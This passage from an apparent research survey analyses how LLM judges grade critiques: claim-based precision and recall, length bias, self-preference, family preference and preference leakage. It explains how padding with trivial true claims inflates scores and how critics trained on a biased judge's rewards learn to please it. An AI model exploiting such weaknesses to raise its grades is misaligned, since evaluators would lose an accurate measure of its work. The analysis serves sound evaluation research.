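| GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 |

The results on ASQA are consistent with the difference between precision and recall. The dataset's partially supported answers leave something out but say nothing false, so a judge that checks only their claims finds no errors. Splitting the reference gives the judge a list of points to look for in the answer, as MetaCritique's recall step does. A prompt that split both the answer and the reference was more accurate on these incomplete answers than the whole-answer prompt, but less accurate than one that split only the reference.

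However, the ranking reversed under a different set of labels. One author labelled 60 of the answers for factual correctness and disagreed with nine of the benchmark's labels. All nine were ASQA answers whose label the author changed from partially supported to supported. One gave the date when the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, which the question asked for, but omitted the earlier date of its passage. By the benchmark's labels, judges that split the reference got 55 to 59 of the 60 answers right, and judges that split the answer got 48 to 53. By the author's labels, judges that split the reference got 50 to 52 right, and judges that split the answer got 54 or 55.

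These differences are only suggestive, because they come from one labeller and 60 answers. But they point to a problem for MetaCritique, since splitting a reference makes a judge better at noticing omissions whether or not they matter. A judge may treat a brief critique that names the decisive error the same way as the answer about the amendment.

Zhang's judges split and checked the claims in a single response, while MetaCritique uses separate prompts for extraction and for each ruling. Zhang did not test designs of that kind, so MetaCritique's splitting may still be useful. But the study shows that a fair comparison would have set MetaCritique against a judge with the same references and an equally detailed prompt. Splitting also did not protect against a poor reference. In a small test with 25 ASQA questions, shortening the reference lowered accuracy by 20 to 24 points whether or not the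 judge split the answer.

### What a count of claims leaves out

F1 gives every claim the same weight, however serious the flaw it describes. Suppose a reference critique lists one critical flaw and four minor ones, each as a single claim. A critic that finds only the critical flaw has a recall of 0.20, and one that finds only the minor flaws has a recall of 0.80. Weighting the claims by Saunders and colleagues' severity scale, with 8 for the critical flaw and 1 for each minor one, would reverse their order, giving the first critic 8/12 (0.67) and the second 4/12 (0.33).

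A count also treats claims as independent, though they often depend on each other. In the water critique of the clay recipe, the claims are that the recipe has no water, that the powders will never bind and that the reader should add a cup of water. All three rest on one misreading, but they count as three false claims. The reference in the example about Kevin and Nick also has three claims: the answer is incorrect, the correct answer is Nick and the model seems to have misunderstood the context. A critic that thinks the answer is right will miss all three.

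For the same reason, the score depends on how finely GPT-4 splits the text. In the critique with eight claims, two were false. If GPT-4 had merged these into one, precision would have been 6/7, or 0.86. If it had split one of them into three, precision would have been 6/10, or 0.60. Human raters gave GPT-4's splitting an average of at least 6.57 out of 7, but they rated whether it extracted the important claims without adding or repeating any, and several ways of splitting a critique could meet that standard.

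The instructions for splitting critiques into claims include a critique of an answer that recommends dusting flour onto bread to sweeten it. One claim is that the correct answer is to use powdered sugar, and another is that sugar is sweet. The second claim supports the first in the original critique, but it counts separately in the score.

Recall is also a problem on tasks where many different critiques would be equally good. One editor might criticise a short story's pacing and another its dialogue, and both could be right. If the reference discusses only pacing, an accurate critique of the dialogue has a recall of 0, so its F1 is also 0. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that recall is unsuitable for creative tasks, because nobody could realistically collect every valid critique. Precision still applies, but many claims about a story are matters of taste that a judge can't simply rule true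 or false.

### One unit per flaw

MultiCritique, a method for producing training data for critics, avoids some of these problems by splitting a critique by flaw. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback*, call each part an analytical critique unit. It describes one flaw and gives its location in the answer, a suggested revision, the criterion the flaw violates and its severity. The water critique would therefore be one unit, with the missing water as the description and the extra cup as the suggestion.

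Four models, including GPT-4, each write a critique of the same answer as a list of these units. GPT-4 then reads all four critiques and sorts every unit into one of seven quality categories. Human annotators defined the categories and gave each a severity score from 1 to 5, which measures how serious the fault in the critique is, not the flaw in the answer. A critique's grade is the sum of its units' scores, so a higher grade means a worse critique.

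Unlike F1, the total distinguishes serious faults in a critique from slight ones. A unit in a category with a score of 5 counts as much as five units in a category with a score of 1. But the total has no equivalent of recall, so a critic that reports one flaw correctly can do as well as one that reports five. Longer critiques also have more chances to accumulate faults.

MultiCritique handles coverage in a separate step. GPT-4 merges the accurate units from all four critiques into a final critique and corrects or drops the rest. The final critique automatically receives a total of 0, as if it had no faults, even though GPT-4 may have kept a false unit or dropped a true one.

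GPT-4's classifications can be wrong, so Lan and colleagues check the grades against the critiques' effects. When two critiques of an answer have totals more than 5 points apart, four small models each revise the answer eight times with each critique. A reward model, trained to predict how good an answer is, then scores the revisions, except on maths problems, where the researchers count correct final answers. They keep the pair only if the critique with the better grade also led to better revisions on average. This check can expose a wrong ranking of two critiques, but it can't show which unit GPT-4 misjudged.

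## Length bias in the judge

Length bias is the effect of a critique's length on its grade when its quality stays the same. If someone adds "This came up while reading the recipe" to the soda critique and its grade rises, the increase is length bias, because the new sentence adds no information about the recipe's faults.

A critique's quality usually changes with its length. A critic needs more words to report five real faults than two, but it can also fill space with trivial faults, invented ones or a summary of the answer. McAleese and colleagues found both patterns in critiques of code. A judge that gives long critiques high grades may therefore be biased, or it may be grading correctly. To find out which, researchers need either critiques that differ only in length or a separate measure of their quality.

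### Early tests on ordinary answers

The first tests used answers rather than critiques. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) describes the "repetitive list attack", a test that Lianmin Zheng and other researchers introduced the same year. It takes an answer containing a list, such as one of round fruits, repeats some of the items, and checks whether a judge rates the repetitive version higher. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated it higher more than 90 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 less than 10 per cent.

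Repetition is a crude kind of padding, so Saito and colleagues looked at natural differences in length. They gave GPT-4 pairs of creative-writing answers that one model had written to the same prompt. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. The researchers acknowledge that the longer answers may have been better, so they also used pairs of conversations for which people had already chosen the more helpful one. GPT-4 usually agreed with people when they had chosen the longer text, but much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. Their measure of this gap in agreement was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5.

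*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines a similar measure:

length bias = accuracy when the longer answer is better − accuracy when the shorter answer is better

A judge that is right on 85 per cent of pairs where the longer answer is better, and 65 per cent of pairs where the shorter answer is better, has a length bias of 0.20. Because accuracy is measured separately for each group, the measure works even if longer answers are usually better. But it assumes that both groups are equally hard to judge. If shorter answers tend to win by narrower margins, even an unbiased judge will show a gap.

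In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of human preferences between long answers, GPT-4o disagreed with people on 419 pairs and chose the longer answer in 248 of them. That looks like a moderate bias toward longer answers, but the count of disagreements alone doesn't show its real size, which depends on how often people preferred the longer answer.

People also favour longer responses. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of spoken dialogue, reports a length preference of 12.9 per cent for human evaluators and 17.3 per cent for model judges. Comparing a judge with people therefore misses any bias they share.

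### Newer judges

Two recent studies appear to disagree about whether length bias is still a problem. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on pairs of chat answers from the MT-Bench benchmark. The correlation between the difference in the two answers' lengths and the judge's choice was below 0.011 for every judge. They conclude that the bias is small, at least with the one prompt they used.

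Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the padded answer minus the share in which it chose the original. All five of the judges in this test were also in the larger study:

| Judge | Norman and colleagues: correlation with length | Soumik: preference for padding |
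|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

Llama 3.3's judgments have almost no correlation with length in one study and show a strong preference for padding in the other. The studies used different prompts and answers, and they also measured different things. The answers in an ordinary pair differ in many ways besides length, and if the longer ones are often worse, their faults can cancel out a judge's preference for length. Soumik's pairs keep the content nearly constant, so a preference for the longer answer comes much closer to the definition of length bias.

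Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padding, so the two Gemini judges may have preferred its style as well as its length. With only 50 pairs, Claude's slight preference for shorter answers could be chance. In another 25 pairs, one answer was a complete text and the other was the same text cut to about 40 per cent of its length. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88 per cent of the time, so even those that favoured padding could usually detect missing content.

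A correlation between length and score can also suggest a length bias that may not exist. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 write and grade answers to 24 exam questions, most of which had an official answer or marking scheme. For every judge, the typical rank correlation between length and score within a question was between 0.60 and 0.74. Yet Sonnet's answers were on average 2.3 times as long as Luna's, and the two models' average scores were almost equal, at 0.875 and 0.868 out of 1. Luna's scores ranged from 0.790 to 0.934 depending on how much reasoning it did, while the length of its answers hardly changed.

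Lin attributes the correlation within each question to answers that cover more of the marking scheme being both longer and better. This is plausible, but no person graded the answers. The averages could also have come out equal if Sonnet's answers were slightly worse than Luna's and the judges rewarded length.

Another way to hold quality fixed is to use pairs that raters consider equally good. *AudioJudge* (2025) used such pairs to test models that judge spoken answers, and every model preferred the longer answer. This had little effect on the ranking of systems, because only about 20 per cent of the pairs were ties and no particular system benefited. The effect may be larger when ranking critics, since some consistently write longer critiques than others.

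### Tests on critiques and feedback

The most direct padding test on feedback is very small. *Generalizing Sports Feedback Generation by Watching Competitions and Reading Books* (2026) added the sentence "This was observed during practice" to coaching feedback and had GPT-4o grade it again. The average specificity score rose from 2.95 to 3.00, and the average score for how easily an athlete could act on the feedback rose from 2.20 to 2.25. If the test used 20 pieces of feedback, as the paper's gender bias test did, each increase equals one piece gaining one point. Because the added sentence was short and neutral, the test also provides little evidence of how a judge would respond to three extra paragraphs of plausible quibbles.

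To check for length bias in CRITICEVAL, Lan and colleagues plotted each critic's average score from GPT-4 against the average number of unique tokens (words or parts of words) in its critiques. They found "almost no relationship" for comparisons, corrections or critiques of single answers, and attribute this to the concise, precise reference critiques that GPT-4 used when scoring.

The plot makes it unlikely that the judge prefers length so strongly that wordy critics outscore terse ones whatever they write. It can't rule out a smaller preference, because differences in quality between critics could hide it. For example, a judge might add half a point for every 100 words beyond the first 100. If one critic writes 100 words and deserves a 6, and another writes 300 words and deserves a 5, both get a 6. The plot is then flat even though the judge gave the second critic an extra point for length.

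Using one dot per critic also hides any length bias among a single critic's critiques, where the longer ones could score higher even when they are no better. Counting unique tokens misses repetition, since a critique that makes the same point three times in the same words has the same count as one that makes it once. And without a matching plot of grades given without references, we can't tell whether the references made the difference.

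Two of the paper's examples suggest that a reference can make a judge stricter about short critiques without making it reward every long one. GPT-4 lowered its score for the one-sentence critique of the koldskål recipe from 8 to 2 when it had the reference, and it began its explanation by calling the critique "extremely brief". But the critique that accepted "In the Mood" as music from the 1920s also got a 2, although it was longer than the reference.

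A later benchmark with a similar design found the opposite pattern. In Zeng, Luo and colleagues' *MM-CRITIC* (2025), critics assess answers to tasks that involve images, and GPT-4.1 grades the critiques against references with a fixed score of 8. Critics that wrote more tended to score higher, and none whose critiques averaged under 1,000 on the paper's length scale scored above 8. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 8.22 and the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 6.91, although their verdicts were about equally accurate (82.9 and 83.4 per cent). Zeng and colleagues attribute the gap to the smaller model's longer critiques.

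Equal accuracy on verdicts makes length bias more plausible here, but the reasons in the longer critiques may have been better. The researchers note that longer critiques often contain fuller, step-by-step reasoning. The references could also explain why the two benchmarks differ. People revised the references in CRITICEVAL, while GPT-4o wrote those in MM-CRITIC from a checklist and the correct answers. A long-winded reference would give wordy critics more to match. Neither study settles whether the judge is biased toward length, because neither changed the length of a critique while keeping its content the same.

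### Padding a count of claims

Splitting a critique into claims doesn't remove the advantage of length. In the earlier MetaCritique example, a critique made eight claims, of which six were true, and had a recall of 0.60. Now its critic adds eight trivial true claims, such as "the recipe lists cornstarch", none of which covers anything new in the reference:

| | True claims | Precision | Recall | F1 |
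|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original critique | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| With eight trivial claims | 14 of 16 | 0.875 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The score will rise even if the judge rules correctly on all 16 claims, because F1 weights every claim equally. Recall limits the gain, since even unlimited padding can only bring precision close to 1 and F1 close to 0.75.

Poor critiques gain more from padding. If only three of the original eight claims were true and recall was still 0.60, F1 would be 0.46. Adding eight trivial but true claims would raise it to 0.64, almost the better critique's score before padding.

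A cap on the number of points limits padding and makes a critic choose what matters most. But if an answer has eight real flaws and the cap is five, a critic can report only five unless it combines several into one point. A thorough critic then looks no better than one that stopped searching after finding five.

Scoring can also penalize trivial claims. The harshest penalty counts them as false, which would cut the padded critique's precision to 6/16, or 0.375, and its F1 to 0.46. That treats a critic that mentions eight small but real slips the same as one that invents eight faults. Leaving trivial claims out of the count is fairer and returns precision to 0.75. Either way, the judge has to decide what is trivial, which can depend on the reader. The misspelt "cook" in the clay recipe is a minor slip to most readers but could confuse a beginner.

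Severity weights avoid a sharp line between trivial and important claims. Suppose the six true claims in the original critique describe one critical flaw, one major flaw and four minor ones. On Saunders and colleagues' scale, these weigh 8, 4 and 1 each, for a total of 16. If the two false claims allege medium flaws, which weigh 2 each, the weighted precision is 16/20, or 0.80. Adding eight true minor claims raises it to 24/28, or 0.86. This gain is less than half the gain without weights, but it disappears only if trivial claims weigh nothing. The weights also increase the effect of mistakes about severity, since a judge that mistakes a minor flaw for a critical one gives it eight times the weight it should have.

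### Removing length from the score

Another approach leaves the judge's grades alone and estimates what they would have been if the texts had been equally long. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. They fit a regression that predicts how likely model m is to beat baseline b on instruction x:

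P(m wins) = logistic(θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x)

The logistic function converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50 per cent. The formula adds up three effects:

- θ_m − θ_b is the difference between the models themselves.
- φ · tanh(Δ/s) is the effect of length. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how much length matters. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference counts for little more than a large one.
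- (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x allows for the difficulty of the instruction.

To correct the win rate, the researchers set Δ to zero, which removes the length term, and average over the instructions:

corrected win rate = 100 × average of logistic(θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x)

One could use the same formula to compare critics. Suppose a critic's own term is 0.2, φ is 1 and difficulty has no effect. Without the length term, the critic would win logistic(0.2), or 55 per cent, of comparisons. If its critiques are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term adds tanh(1), or 0.76, and the critic wins logistic(0.96), or 72 per cent.

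The correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 per cent before the correction and from 41.9 to 51.6 per cent after it. The correlation between the benchmark's ranking and one based on people's votes also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

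When used on critics, the method's weakness is that it treats all of length's effect as bias. A critic's critiques will be longest where it found the most faults, and an unbiased judge will prefer them there. Because these long critiques win, the regression gives φ a positive value and removes the effect. In the example, the fall from 72 to 55 per cent would then remove credit that the critic had earned by finding more faults. Adding the number of confirmed faults to the regression would help, but someone would first have to confirm them.

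The correction can also reward short, poor critiques. Dubois and colleagues point out that a developer could cut a model's answers short on instructions it handles badly, so that the regression attributes its losses to length. They limit this by penalising large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute losses to the model first. A critic that writes a single line whenever it fails to find the fault might produce the same pattern, even if its developer did not intend it.

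A single φ for each model may also be too simple. Saito and colleagues found that the relationship between length and GPT-4's preference differed across their three writing prompts, and they warn that this makes the bias difficult to correct later.

Comparing only critiques of similar length avoids the regression, but it discards data and can leave an unrepresentative sample. If one critic usually writes 300 words and another 100, the few matching pairs will often come from answers where the first found unusually few problems or the second found unusually many. The comparison then leaves out most cases where the first critic's thoroughness made a difference.

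## Self-preference in the judge

A grade can also depend on which model wrote the critique. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to grade its own texts, or those of its model family, higher than their quality warrants. A strong model may be right to give its own critiques high grades, so measuring self-preference requires an independent measure of quality. With human grades, the calculation is:

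self-preference = (judge's score for its own critiques − judge's score for others) − (human score for the judge's critiques − human score for others)

If a judge gives its own critiques an average of 6.0 and a rival's 5.0, while people give them 5.5 and 5.1, the judge's self-preference is (6.0 − 5.0) − (5.5 − 5.1) = 0.6 points. General leniency cancels out because it raises both of the judge's scores. When answers are either right or wrong, an answer key can replace the human grades.

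A judge's apparent self-preference can depend on which rival is used for comparison. In the Shepherd experiment, GPT-4 graded critiques by ChatGPT, which comes from the same company. In the printed averages, GPT-4 put ChatGPT 0.88 points ahead of Shepherd and the human raters put it 0.18 ahead, so the apparent favouritism is 0.70 points. The same calculation gives 0.01 with SelFee as the rival and −0.12 with Alpaca. GPT-4 was about equally lenient to ChatGPT, SelFee and Alpaca, so its leniency wasn't specific to the critic from its own company.

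The formula can also make a poor judge look biased. A judge that gives every critique a 5 has no preference, but if people score the judge's own critiques two points below a rival's, the formula gives 0 − (−2) = 2 points of self-preference.

A judge might favour four kinds of text:

- text that it wrote itself
- text by other models in its family
- text by models trained on its outputs, which researchers call preference leakage
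- text by any model, over text by people

### Recognition and familiarity

The first proposed cause was that judges recognise their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models compare summaries of news articles. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports their finding that the better a model recognised its own text, the more it favoured that text. This doesn't establish that recognition causes the preference, because a third factor could produce both.

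One candidate is familiarity, which Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) measured by perplexity. Perplexity is how unpredictable a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing between four equally likely ones. A model's own text tends to have a low perplexity for that model, and text by others in a similar style can too. If judges favour predictable text, they will favour their own even when they can't identify it as theirs.

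### Justified and unjustified preference

Chen, Wei and colleagues used maths, factual and coding questions with known answers to measure how often a judge is right to prefer its own answer. Each of 11 judges compared its own answers with those of seven other models. When exactly one of the two answers was correct, a judge's choice of its own answer counted as legitimate if that answer was correct and harmful if it was wrong.

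On maths, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97 per cent of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86 per cent of the time. Both figures can be true because the model was seldom wrong. If a judge's own answer is the correct one in 95 of 100 pairs, and it chooses its own answer in all 95 and in 4 of the other 5, then about 96 per cent of those choices are correct, even though it chose its own answer in 80 per cent of the pairs where that answer was wrong. A judge that grades its own critiques could likewise look fair on average while missing most of the bad ones.

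A judge may defend a wrong answer without favouring itself, however. If it misunderstood the problem when answering, it may find the same sort of mistake convincing in anyone's answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question:

excess = probability of a vote for its own inferior answer − probability of a vote for another model's inferior answer

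They reran four earlier studies with this control, a total of 37,448 comparisons, and only 10.4 per cent of the measured self-preference remained. These are some of the individual results:

| Judge and task | Vote for its own inferior answer | Excess, in points | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual | 65.4% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 32.9% | −4.7 | 129 |
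| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 | 59 |

The first two judges favoured their own errors, although the Qwen figure comes from only 20 questions. Llama 3.1 8B appeared biased before the control, but with the control it was slightly more likely to vote for other models' wrong answers than its own. In the last row, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries less support than other models' inferior ones, which weakens the early evidence from news summaries. However, GPT-5, not people, judged which summaries were inferior.

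The control may remove too much, because if the substitute answer comes from a model in the judge's family, it subtracts any preference for that family along with the judge's general weakness. It also tests only answers. An equivalent test for critiques would compare how often a judge accepts its own false objections with how often it accepts other critics' false objections to the same answers.

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied open-ended questions, which have no answer key. They used the combined choices of three other models as a "gold" judgement and subtracted the gold win rate from the win rate each judge gave its own answers. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct chose its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3 per cent of the time. The gold rate was 54.5 per cent, so the judge slightly underrated its own answers.

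Larger models were less biased by this measure. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B scored 2.1. This seems to contradict Chen, Wei and colleagues' finding that stronger models are more likely to defend their errors, but the two measures have different weaknesses. A judge that guesses will choose its own answer half the time. If its answers deserve to win only 8 per cent of comparisons, it will score 42 points without favouring its own answers, so the smallest model's score may mostly reflect poor judging. The large models' scores are too small to mean much, because the gold judgements are imprecise. In a check on 100 pairs, they matched human judgements on 74 per cent and gave one model a win rate of 66 per cent, compared with 63 per cent from people.

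### Preference for the family

Researchers can measure family preference by comparing how different judges treat the same model. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) did this with four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. No judge saw answers it had written itself.

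The Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family's answers 7.6 points more support than the other three judges did on average. Qwen's answers got 62.0 per cent from the Qwen judge and 54.4 per cent from the others, while Yi's got 49.7 per cent from the Yi judge and 42.1 per cent from the others. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families is misleading, because it makes the Qwen judge appear strongly biased (62.0 against an average of 46.0 per cent) and the Yi judge appear unbiased (49.7 against 50.1 per cent).

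Awuni and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the support that judge j gives family c into two effects:

support = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

Here b_c is the quality of family c's answers as rated by all the judges, and γ_jc is any extra support from judge j. Comparing families under one judge gives 4/3 × (b + γ), which mixes quality with favouritism, while comparing judges on one family gives 4/3 × γ, because the family's quality cancels out. By the second method, all four judges favoured their own families, by 6.7 points on average, ranging from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

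Human choices didn't explain the effect. On 248 pairs where two raters agreed on the better answer, adding their choice to a regression changed the same-family coefficient only from 0.370 to 0.382. The raters agreed moderately across all the pairs they labelled, with a kappa of 0.48, so small differences in quality could still play a part. The average of 6.7 points may also be too low, because the judges reversed their choice in 55.4 per cent of pairs when the order of the answers changed. The researchers counted these pairs as ties, which hides any family preference in them.

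The study also supports familiarity as an explanation. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for text from the judge's family and −1.38 for other text, or perplexities of roughly 2 and 4. Controlling for this difference reduced the same-family coefficient from 0.299 to 0.116, a fall of 61 per cent. That figure can't be read as the share of the same-family preference that familiarity causes, because something else could make a text both more predictable to a judge and better in its view. A direct test would change how predictable a text is while keeping its quality the same.

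Not every model favours itself or its family. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated a positive self-bias for GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none for two earlier Claude models, and a negative one for Llama 3 8B. It found no family bias in Llama or Mistral models. In *UDA* (2025), judges' ratings of their own answers on one benchmark ranged from 38 per cent below to 90 per cent above other judges' ratings. Because the bias varies between judges, researchers can't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every judge's grades.

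### Preference leakage

Many critics learn from critiques that a stronger model wrote, and that model often also serves as the judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether this gives the trained model an advantage, using ordinary answers rather than critiques. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set. The three large models then judged the students against each other.

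The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate from its own teacher exceeds the average of its win rates from both teachers, averaged over the two students. For example, if each teacher gives its own student 62 per cent of the wins and the other student 38 per cent, each student's average is 50 per cent and the score is (62 − 50) / 50, or 24 per cent. Because both teachers judge the same answers, a real difference in quality between the students can't by itself produce a high score.

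With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini, but −0.1 per cent for GPT-4o and Llama. A score near zero means only that the two judges treated the students alike, which could happen because neither was biased or because both liked the same style. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell as the judge became less closely related to the teacher:

| Judge's relation to the student's teacher | Average leakage score |
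|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The second row shows that the preference can pass through an intermediate model. Developers might therefore train a critic that the judge favours without ever using the judge's text directly. Li and colleagues also mixed the teacher's text with text from people and other models. Leakage rose with the share of the teacher's text, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared.

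Judges don't seem to favour their students' answers because they recognise them. When asked to identify those answers, the judges did about as well as guessing. But a small classifier trained for the task identified which student had written an answer 82.4 per cent of the time, so the students had inherited detectable habits. In a later run with a newer Gemini judge, having another model neutralise the style of the answers cut the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. Neutralising the format cut it to 9.8 per cent, and neutralising the wording cut it to 11.2 per cent.

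DeShong and colleagues looked for both family preference and leakage in the grading of feedback. Their two dental hygiene coaches, based on Granite and Qwen models, were trained on feedback written by Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers compared each possibly biased judge with a control judge and checked whether any advantage grew as the coaches trained on more of Claude's text. No judge met their criterion for bias. However, a small bias is still possible, because the criterion required a statistically clear difference and, for leakage, one that appeared with both coaches.

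### Model-written and human-written feedback

A judge may also prefer the way models write in general. The most direct evidence on feedback comes from *MAGIC* (Jordan, Yin and colleagues, 2025). *MAGIC* presents a system in which several copies of a model each assess one aspect of an essay and another combines their comments. The essays came from practice tests for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, and the testing company had published a commentary on each. OpenAI's o4-mini compared these commentaries with feedback from Google's Gemma 3 12B.

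To check the judge, two of the researchers chose the better feedback in 12 pairs on five criteria, and a third settled their disagreements. These are the kappas:

| Criterion | Between the two raters | Between o4-mini and the settled choice |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the essay | 0.750 | 0.182 |
| Highlighting weaknesses | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| Highlighting strengths | 0.314 | 0.314 |
| Specific and actionable | 0.800 | 0.000 |
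| Helpful overall | 0.526 | 0.000 |
| Average | 0.578 | 0.139 |

Jordan and colleagues conclude that model judges are biased towards model-written feedback. The judge's two kappas of 0 fit this, because o4-mini chose the system's feedback every time on those criteria in the main experiment. The raters' positive kappas show that they both preferred the human commentary at least once on each of those criteria. But a judge that always makes the same choice gets a kappa of 0, however often the raters agree with it. Without those two criteria, the average kappa is 0.52 between the raters and 0.23 for the judge.

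Twelve pairs are too few for precise figures, since changing one choice moves raw agreement by more than 8 percentage points. The raters were also assessing their own system. They labelled their choices "LLM" and "Human", so they may have known which feedback came from the LLM.

Even a real preference for Gemma's feedback could have other causes. The feedback averaged 238 words, compared with 198 for the commentaries, so length bias may have contributed. The two also had different purposes. The published example of a commentary explains why an essay earned a 4, while the system's feedback covers what the student should improve. A judge asked which is more actionable could reasonably choose the feedback. Also, o4-mini did not prefer every model to the human commentators. It judged feedback from Llama 3.3 70B, working from a single prompt, more relevant than the commentary in only 4.2 per cent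 of cases and more helpful overall in 41.7 per cent.

A better test would use more pairs and independent raters who don't know the source of each critique. The human and model critiques would also follow the same instructions and be similar in length.

### Remedies and what they leave in place

The simplest remedy is to choose a judge from a different model family than the critics. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends keeping the judge's family out of every system under test, but warns that the bias may persist because models share training text. Using a different family also doesn't prevent leakage if a critic was trained on the judge's outputs, which is hard to check because most developers don't disclose their training data. A judge from another family can still favour model-written text over human-written text, and it can make the same mistakes as the critic, which is a separate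 problem from favouritism.

A mixed panel reduces the influence of any one judge. If one of four judges raises its support for a critic from its family by 6.7 points, the panel's average rises by about 1.7. A panel with one judge from each critic's family gives every critic one favourable judge, but their preferences cancel out only if they are equally strong. With Gemma's 8.4 points and Llama's 3.4, a four-judge panel would favour Gemma over Llama by about 1.3 points. When Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel with one in which a judge shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5 per cent of outcomes changed. Some of these changes could come from other differences between the judges, such as how often they choose the first answer.

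Paraphrasing removes some of the familiar style. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" style, which reduced Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference from 18.7 to 7.2 points and Llama-3.1-70B's from 3.3 to 1.4. With critiques, the rewriter may change the claims. If it turns "this step may be invalid" into "this step is invalid", the judge will grade an objection that the critic didn't make. The new text also has the rewriter's style, which judges from the rewriter's family could favour.

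Paraphrasing did not help in every test. Li and colleagues used pairs with human labels in which a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, had written one of the answers. They measured how often GPT-4 wrongly favoured each side:

error bias = share of the rival's deserved wins that GPT-4 gave to the related model − share of the related model's deserved wins that GPT-4 gave to the rival

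This was 17.8 at the start and 18.7 after paraphrasing. Having GPT-4 reason before its verdict reduced it to 15.6. Other studies give mixed evidence on reasoning. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges defended fewer of their own errors when they reasoned first, and fewer still with long reasoning. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, the benefit was inconsistent, and self-preference appeared to increase in Qwen models.

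A reference critique gives the judge less room to apply its own taste, particularly if it only has to decide whether two texts identify the same error. Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as maths, and higher on subjective ones, such as writing. But a reference written by a model from the judge's own family can reintroduce self-preference, because critics that resemble the judge will tend to make the same points as the reference in the same way. GPT-3.5 may have done this in the MetaCritique tests.

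The most effective remedy in Li and colleagues' test was to adjust the judge's scores using a separate set of examples, which cut the error bias from 17.8 to 7.3. Researchers can similarly correct each critic's pass rate using a human-graded sample of its critiques. This works whether the judge favours a critic because of its family, its training data or its style, and researchers don't need to know which. However, individual critiques may still have inflated grades, and the correction doesn't remove any preference the human raters have for a certain kind of writing.

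## Using the judge's grades to train critics

A biased judge does limited harm when researchers only use its grades to compare critics, because the grades don't change the critiques. When the grades become a reward in training, the critic learns to write whatever the judge grades highly. Most of this training is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several outputs for the same task and training makes those with higher rewards more likely.

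### Rewarding real flaws

For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, researchers at the company DeepSeek collected 17,503 proof problems from mathematics contests and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. The critic had to describe each proof's flaws and predict its score. This was its first reward:

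reward = format × (1 − |predicted score − expert score|)

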